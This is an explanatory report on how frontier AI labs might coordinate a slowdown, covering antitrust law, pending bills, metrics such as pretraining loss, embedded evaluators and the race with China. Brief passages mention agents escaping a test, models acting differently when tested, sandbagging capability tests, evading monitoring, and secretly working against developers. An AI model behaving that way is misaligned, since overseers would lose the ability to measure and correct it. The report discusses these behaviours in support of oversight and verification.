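Competition doesn't reliably keep safety standards up, so labs that want higher standards or a slower pace might try to agree on them. In the United States, that agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and good motives are not a defense. Antitrust law treats rivals who agree to hold back their products much like rivals who agree on prices, because customers lose out either way.

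The ban covers agreements to limit innovation as well as quantity. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI labs compete largely on how good their models are, so an agreement to improve them more slowly would limit part of what customers pay for.

### How courts would judge it

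Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. A coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, as the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). If a court saw it that way, the labs would lose once the plaintiffs proved that the agreement existed, however much danger the pause had averted.

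Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement of this rule from a 1984 case about televised college football. The Court didn't apply the rule in that case, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. It instead weighed the effects of the limit on broadcasts, and still struck the limit down. Labs could ask a court to weigh the effects of their agreement too, but they would have a weaker case, since a company can build an AI model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

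Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. The labs' main argument for a slowdown, that competition makes them careless, is very similar to the engineers' argument.

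Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the labs. But bad engineering also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the society's rule was still struck down. The labs would do better to argue that their agreement helped competition. For example, customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so the labs could reasonably defend a common test as a way to help customers compare products. That argument would be a poor defence of a limit on how good the products can get.

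### From safer to riskier cooperation

The legally safest course is for each lab to set its own limit. Violating Section 1 requires an agreement, so a lab that slows down alone doesn't break it. Anthropic's 14-day rule is legal for this reason. Labs may even copy each other's restraint, provided each decides for itself. So the reciprocity in the repeated games above, where each lab paces as long as it sees the others pacing, could arise legally. The legal risk grows if the labs start exchanging promises about pacing.

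Sharing reports of accidents carries little legal risk. If one lab tells the others how its agents escaped from a test, the others can fix the same flaw without selling any less. Including the release date of its next model would be riskier, because rivals could use that to coordinate their own releases.

Shared test standards are usually legally defensible too, depending on what the labs do with them. If labs agree only on how to measure hacking ability, each can still release what it likes, but they lose that freedom if they also agree not to release any model above a certain score. A standard can also shut out competitors, for instance if only the richest labs can afford the tests.

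Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that goes further. Labs test their models for dangerous abilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until they have all dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend if each lab signed a separate contract with the same auditor than if the labs signed a contract with each other. Even then, one lab's failed test would stop work on another lab's product.

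A binding cap on progress is the legally riskiest form of agreement. No one will trust a cap without clear terms, outside checks and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Judges generally won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, either. The law is therefore a bigger obstacle in a prisoner's dilemma, where the labs need penalties, than in a stag hunt, where it may be enough for each lab to let outsiders see that it has slowed.

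### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A lawsuit may soon test some of this. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less.

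According to the complaint, the agreement mostly took shape on September 12. Amodei published his essay calling for a coordinated slowdown that day, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each replied in support (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by employees of frontier companies as an earlier sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

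The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence because it shows direct contact between rivals, but the companies could have been discussing how to test models rather than how fast to build them.

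An agreement can be illegal even if it is neither secret nor written down, but executives who endorse a slower pace in principle haven't necessarily agreed with each other to slow down. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show a shared limit on the pace of development, a starting date or a penalty for labs that exceeded the limit. They must also show that subscribers were harmed, which is harder now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since September.

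The companies' simplest defence is that they never agreed to slow down. If that is true, the lawsuit should fail, but there would also be no coordinated slowdown yet to benefit the public.

The plaintiffs want an order ending the alleged agreement and treble damages, which are three times what subscribers lost. As an invented example, if the four companies had 50 million paying subscribers at $240 a year, and a slowdown made each subscription worth 10% less, subscribers would lose $1.2 billion a year. Trebled, that is $3.6 billion, and a court could make any one of the companies pay all of it. A lab like Anthropic, which takes in several times that much in a single quarter, could probably survive losing. The court order might matter more, because it would end the slowdown.

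The case is at an early stage, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December.

### Asking for permission

Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay, where he wrote that the US government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman replied that OpenAI could start reassuring others about its safety without an exemption or a new law.

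The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could reassure other labs by opening itself to outside inspection, which it can legally do alone, while Amodei was asking for rivals to be allowed to talk. The plaintiffs use both statements against the companies, treating Amodei's request as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The inference from Amodei's request is weak, because a careful company would ask for permission before agreeing to anything.

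A waiver from the administration would also give the labs only partial protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, and either can tell a company in advance whether it would object to a plan. The Justice Department does this in a business review letter, which doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Full protection has to come from an act of Congress. An existing law, the Defense Production Act, might help. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims.

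So far the administration has shown little sympathy. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By that account, the companies wanted an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, much broader than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

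The FTC has also opened an investigation into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), which cites an anonymous official. That investigation is separate from an antitrust case over the slowdown. Before any of this, the FTC and the Justice Department had begun a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead notes that several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work.

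Congress is divided over whether to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow one in this year's defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption too. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that the labs need guidance from the agencies but no exemption. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that once officials accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would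 face demands to accept many other social goals.

Some state legislators want the labs to go ahead anyway. On September 3, more than a week before Amodei's essay, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five signatories, who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, want the labs to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. They present it as a supplement to government action, which they expect to be too slow.

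The five legislators' statement doesn't mention antitrust law, although a jointly negotiated limit is the riskiest kind of agreement under that law. The statement doesn't protect the labs either, because a state can sometimes shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it adopts a clear policy and actively supervises what they do. A lab that followed the legislators' advice could be sued by the attorney general of one of their own states.

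### How a law would avoid the problem

If Congress ordered every lab to slow down, the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. Felstead calls such an order the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it was the least likely in the near term. The labs could also campaign together for such a law, since antitrust law generally protects joint efforts to persuade the government.

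The government has already slowed a release without any agreement between rivals. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI complied, and the administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. But a request like this delays only one company, and its competitors can keep going.

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only one would directly let the government limit how fast every covered developer improves its models, according to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

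| Bill | Main method | Could it limit everyone's pace? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check developers | No, but the government could block particular models |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before each release of an advanced model | Indirectly, by delaying releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models against official standards | Yes, by limiting growth in capabilities or the inputs to development |

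The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version relied on public reports about each model, reports of serious incidents and licensed verifiers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Its sponsor has since revised that version. Rules like these could make a lab more careful, but they wouldn't limit how fast it could go.

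The MONITOR Act would give the government more control over when labs release models. If approval took three months, every new model would reach customers at least three months later. But a lab could still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so requiring approval for releases might do little about recursive self-improvement.

The SAFE AI Act would deal with that directly by letting a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated research. The bill doesn't set the bounds, so the regulator would have to decide whether to give all companies the same limit or let those behind catch up. The bill is only a discussion draft. Most of its measures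 would take effect after 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

Any of these laws would apply only where the United States can enforce it, and a limit on pace would need a reliable way to measure compliance.

### A real barrier and a possible excuse

Critics suspect that the labs' talk of antitrust is self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller makes the milder argument that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

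Antitrust law is a real barrier to a private, binding cap on progress. Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against one, even if the labs could verify compliance. The risk of years in court, treble damages, and further lawsuits from states and customers is enough to deter a lab that sincerely wants a deal, even if it might eventually win.

The law is a poor excuse for not taking other steps. A lab can slow down alone, publish its test results, admit outside evaluators and share reports of accidents. It can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The law also isn't the only reason labs haven't paused. No lab stopped when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, and Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. An exemption would have let them discuss a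 pause, but it wouldn't have given them that confidence.

Outsiders can also use the legal problem to test whether a lab wants to slow down. If only antitrust law is stopping it, the lab should welcome a binding legal limit on every lab's pace, since that would remove the obstacle. It might reasonably object to a badly drafted bill, but if it opposed every workable version, antitrust law would no longer explain its refusal to slow down.

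## Could rivals check that everyone had slowed down?

A limit on the pace of AI has to be checked, whether it comes from a law or from a deal between labs. The limit must apply to something people can measure, someone must be able to find out when a lab exceeds it, and the response must leave that lab worse off than if it had complied. Even a precise limit does little if labs can train models in secret or if nothing happens after inspectors report a breach.

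### How slow detection rewards cheating

Suppose two labs agree to develop AI at half their full speed, and Lab A secretly goes back to full speed. For every month it cheats, it gains half a month's lead over Lab B. If a month's lead is worth $2 billion to A and the penalty for cheating is $3 billion, A breaks even after three months. If inspectors catch it after two months, it ends up $1 billion worse off. If they take six months, its lead is worth $6 billion and it ends up $3 billion ahead.

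Recursive self-improvement would worsen this problem by making each month of lead more valuable. If a month were worth $10 billion, A would profit from any cheating that lasted more than 18 days.

One remedy is a bigger penalty. Another is to make A stop until B has caught up. At half speed, B needs as long to catch up as A spent cheating, so a lab caught after six months would have to stop for six months. But only a government or a court could force a lab to do that. Without one, B's main response would be to start racing again, which is bad for B too.

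Inspectors can also accuse honest labs of cheating. Suppose seven labs all keep to a deal, and each has a 1% chance each month of being wrongly reported. The chance of at least one false report within a year is 57%. If the labs started racing after any report, the deal probably wouldn't last a year, so they would do better to respond first with a closer inspection.

### What pretraining loss measures

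The two leading labs have proposed different ways to measure pace. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that labs use pretraining loss as a common measure and published OpenAI's figures. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with his company's loss curve and some objections.

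A language model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the whole text.

For example, suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the model's loss is their average, 1.39. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69. The weaker model has a perplexity of 4, which means it is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The better model has a perplexity of 2.

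OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70.

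Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the test loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

### The case for a limit on loss

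Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements". No lab would cross a limit until researchers had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. To take a hypothetical example, the labs might agree not to go below a loss of 0.70 until their monitors caught 99 out of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms keep pace with safety research.

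His main argument for loss is that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in pretraining drives much of the other progress in AI. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A lab could therefore see that it was approaching the limit before it finished building a dangerous model.

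Pachocki named four weaknesses himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Labs' figures are hard to compare.
- A given loss doesn't correspond to a particular dangerous ability.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and his co-authors, who work on AI forecasts and policy, think an outside body could fairly easily solve the comparison problem by testing every lab's models on the same text. They aren't very worried about the lack of a link to particular dangers, because they think AI should slow down now anyway.

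### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why a limit on loss wouldn't be enough.

His first point is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. The table uses losses from OpenAI and scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as given in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

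| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss even though their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

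Labs could also cheat by making their loss look worse than it should. Kaplan thinks a lab could easily do this by adjusting how it trains a model, without making the model any weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they would find it harder to judge a lab that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its models to predict several tokens at once, since it might have good technical reasons. They would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out any abilities the lab had hidden.

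Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post.

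He would still track loss but add three other measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors embedded in the labs would verify the figures. He would combine these measures with Amodei's waiting period, during which a lab doesn't use its newest model to research better ones.

The two proposals are closer than they look, because Pachocki also asked for other measurements and raised the problem of progress after pretraining himself. Larsen and colleagues think labs should adopt a limit on loss before they agree on the rest, since a flawed standard would still slow things down and could be improved. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the best argument for waiting, because a limit that moved research towards a riskier method could do harm, while a loophole would only make the limit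 less effective.

Each lab's position also suits its own interests. If Anthropic is about two months ahead in pretraining, as one outsider estimated from the published curves, a common limit on loss would probably stop Anthropic first. The two labs are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a limit on overall capability would stop both at about the same time. This doesn't make either argument wrong, but it suggests that the labs would bargain over which measure to use.

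### Progress that labs save up

Labs that obeyed a limit on loss could keep looking for better training methods. If every lab stopped at the limit for six months while its researchers kept making discoveries, the next training run after the limit was lifted could use six months of discoveries at once. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang.

An overhang also makes cheating more rewarding. Lab A in the earlier example gained its lead gradually, but a lab with a store of unused methods could gain months in a single training run, and so could anyone who stole those methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into pretraining methods as well, although inspectors would find that research harder to check than training runs.

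They still think a delay followed by a jump is usually better than no delay. The delay gives safety researchers extra time, and the labs might lift the limit gradually or not at all. Nearly every way of slowing down makes a similar jump possible. If labs moved computers from research to serving customers, for instance, they could later move them back.

### Other measures of pace

A lab could keep within a limit on any single measure and still advance.

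| What the deal limits | What makes it useful | How a lab could comply and still advance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Large data centers are hard to hide | Find methods that need less of it |
| Pretraining loss | Labs can forecast it and see it during training | Use more reinforcement learning, or make the loss look worse |
| Score on a capability index | It reflects every stage of training | Make the model underperform on the tests, or improve skills they don't cover |
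| Share of research done by AI | It deals directly with recursive self-improvement | Have people approve work they barely read, or hire more people and run more AI |

Anthropic recently revealed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and many with far fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A computing limit of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per model would have allowed all of these models. But Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research. Labs also use it for experiments, so a limit on a lab's total use for research would be harder to avoid than a limit on each training run.

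An index avoids ranking GPT-4.5 above o3, but a lab can score a model only once it exists and could already be helping with research. The tests also become less useful as models improve. In November, researchers at METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

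The share of research done by AI is closest to what worries Amodei and Kaplan, but it depends heavily on what a lab counts. OpenAI said in September that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By that count, AI did about three quarters of the work. But Fortune (2026) reported that most of the tasks agents completed in four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and that researchers rarely handed over high-level planning. AI's share would be very small if a lab counted only that planning.

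A lab could also easily stay within a ratio while growing. If it were limited to three agent workdays per human workday, it could double both its staff and its agents and get twice as much done.

Combining measures closes some of these loopholes. A lab that shifted its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would stay within a limit on loss, but its index score would rise. A lab that made its model fail the index tests would still have to explain why it had used so much computing power. But combining them would also require labs to agree on more numbers and show more of their work to outsiders.

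### What embedded evaluators can see

Most of these measurements come from inside the labs, so rivals need someone there whom they trust. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in labs the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. In his plan, the evaluators would check that a lab follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models.

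Evaluators who see only a finished model can't check whether a lab has slowed down, because by then the lab may have been using the model internally for months. Some dangers also depend on how well the lab monitors its systems, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

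With full access, evaluators could compare a lab's stated loss with its training records, look for undeclared runs and ask staff how they use AI in their research. They could still miss a project run on rented computers outside the lab's normal systems, or a new training method known to only a few researchers. Larger labs are also harder to watch, and evaluation teams have so far been small.

Anthropic was the first of the two leading labs to admit independent evaluators. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can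 remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilot projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners:

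- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models might secretly work against their developers.
- **METR** is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans to test its monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- **Goodfire** is studying what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

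OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement. The limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

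Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing good partners. The pilot could still become broader.

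For a deal on pace, what the pilots examine matters as much as the access they give evaluators. OpenAI's evaluators are examining whether its models are safe, and none is assigned to check how fast OpenAI is progressing. METR has studied the pace of research at Anthropic, but a rival would want the same study done at both companies. METR now has people inside both, so it is well placed to do this if OpenAI broadens its assignment.

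### Are evaluators like bank supervisors?

Both Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar. A lab's training records, like a bank's accounts, are too complicated and sensitive to publish, so an outsider reads them on everyone else's behalf.

The comparison with bank supervision fits less well when the outsider finds something wrong. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant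 with similar ties to a client would have to step aside.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's right to publish partly addresses the criticism. Bank supervisors usually have to keep their findings confidential, but METR can tell the public and Anthropic's rivals what it has seen. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, its rivals would also know that something might be wrong.

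How much authority evaluators need depends on which game the labs are in. A trustworthy report may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone must also be able to punish cheating. Evaluators with authority may still act too slowly. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

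### Pledges that depend on others

A conditional pledge binds a lab only if enough other labs make the same pledge. For example, a lab might promise not to train any model below a certain loss for a year, starting once six named competitors have promised the same.

A conditional pledge removes the risk of going first. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab that slowed down while its rival raced got −30, compared with −25 if it raced too. A lab that signs a conditional pledge gets −25 if its rival refuses to sign, because neither lab is bound, and 18.5 if the rival signs and both keep their word. If both labs would keep the pledge, signing can't leave a lab worse off than refusing.

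Conditional pledges also make it easier to bring in many labs. In the earlier stag hunt, a lab had to be 54% sure that nobody else would race, which was difficult with six rivals even if each was 90% reliable. If the pledge takes effect only when all seven have signed, the lab no longer has to guess who will join. It still has to trust the others to keep the pledge, so evaluators are needed to check that they do.

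The hard part is deciding how many labs must sign. If all seven must, any one of them can block the deal, including a Chinese lab that outsiders may find harder to inspect. If five are enough, each lab may hope that five others will sign while it stays out and races. The five might also refuse to slow down if the two left out were their strongest competitors. Naming the labs that must join would make more sense than setting a number.

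Pledges of this kind don't stop a lab from cheating once the deal has begun, and rivals who exchange them could still face an antitrust suit. They also don't persuade a lab that would rather win than slow down, which could refuse to sign or could sign with a condition that nobody will meet, such as the agreement of every AI developer in the world.

Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Anthropic endorsed a slowdown on the condition that its peers joined and someone could enforce it. Neither statement was yet a pledge that could take effect, because neither specified which labs had to join, what limit they would keep to, or who would judge whether they had complied.

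## Does competition with China rule out a slowdown?

Even if a law or a deal bound every American lab, Chinese labs could continue at full speed. If they pulled ahead, China might gain a permanent military advantage. Someone who expects China's leaders to use that advantage to dominate other countries can accept that moving fast is dangerous and still think losing would be worse.

Senior American officials argue that competition with China rules out a slowdown. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, as saying that "the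 risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In his remark, Bessent did not say how far American labs could slow down before China caught up. He also assumed that China would refuse a deal to slow down further.

### Spending the lead

Suppose the best American models are eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and labs in both countries move at the same speed. If all the American labs drop to half speed while the Chinese labs carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. In that time the American labs make the progress they would otherwise have made in eight months, so safety researchers gain eight months. At any reduced speed, the time gained before the lead runs out equals the lead. If the United States wanted to keep a two-month lead, it could gain six months.

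American labs can therefore slow down without China's agreement and still stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than their lead. To slow down further, they would need a deal with China, some way to slow Chinese labs, or a willingness to fall behind.

Amodei's plan, in which democracies pace themselves before seeking a deal with authoritarian governments, has a similar limit. He fears that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which implies that democracies should slow down alone only while they can stay ahead. But the extra year or two he wants for safety work is longer than the eight months in the example. The chip export controls he supports could help by slowing Chinese labs.

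The China argument is much weaker against a single lab slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so if Anthropic slowed alone, OpenAI would preserve most of the American lead. Anthropic might lose customers, but that is not a national problem.

### How copying changes the calculation

Chinese labs learn from American research papers and open-weight models. They also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

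A release can help rivals even when the developer does not explain how it built the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not disclose its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later.

Copying lets the leader slow down for longer before losing its lead, because a follower that depends on the leader slows down too. Suppose half of the Chinese labs' speed in the example comes from copying. When the American labs drop to half speed, they produce half as much to copy, so the Chinese labs fall to three quarters of full speed. The eight-month lead lasts 32 months instead of 16, and safety researchers gain 16 months instead of eight. If Chinese labs could stay at full speed for the first four months by copying existing American models, the gain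 would be 14 months.

If American labs stopped all copying, Chinese labs would also move at half speed, and the lead would last indefinitely. A government that fears losing the lead therefore has good reason to make labs protect their models. Arbel and Tokson think security at American labs is often too weak to keep out skilled state-backed hackers, especially when labs are rushing.

The figure for the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying is invented, and nobody can measure that share well. It would shrink if Chinese labs did more original research. If recursive self-improvement made leads compound, a government might refuse to give up even one month of its lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last, because research usually brings diminishing returns and every lab needs hardware and electricity. But they wrote in May, before the acceleration Amodei described this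 summer.

### How far ahead are the American labs?

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The exact gap depends on the measure used.

One way to measure the lead is to time how long a rival takes to match a particular advance. The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is one such estimate, but it is nearly two years old and covers only one technique. Another way is to compare models on the same tests on the same date. When Artificial Analysis did this in September 2026, Moonshot and Z.AI ranked above Google but below Anthropic and OpenAI, so only some American labs were ahead at that point. Rankings don't show how many months a lab needs to catch up.

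Public tests don't cover models that labs haven't released. In September, days after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported. The American lead could therefore be longer than public tests show, unless Chinese labs are holding back equally strong models.

China's shortage of advanced chips may also make it harder for the country to catch up. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent has an interest in saying that his government's controls work.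 Chinese commentators respond that more controls will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. Both could be right if the controls slow China now but help its chip industry later.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made it. If a Chinese open-weight model took the lead, American labs could study it in the same way, so they might not stay behind. But a Chinese company could stop publishing its models' weights once it was ahead.

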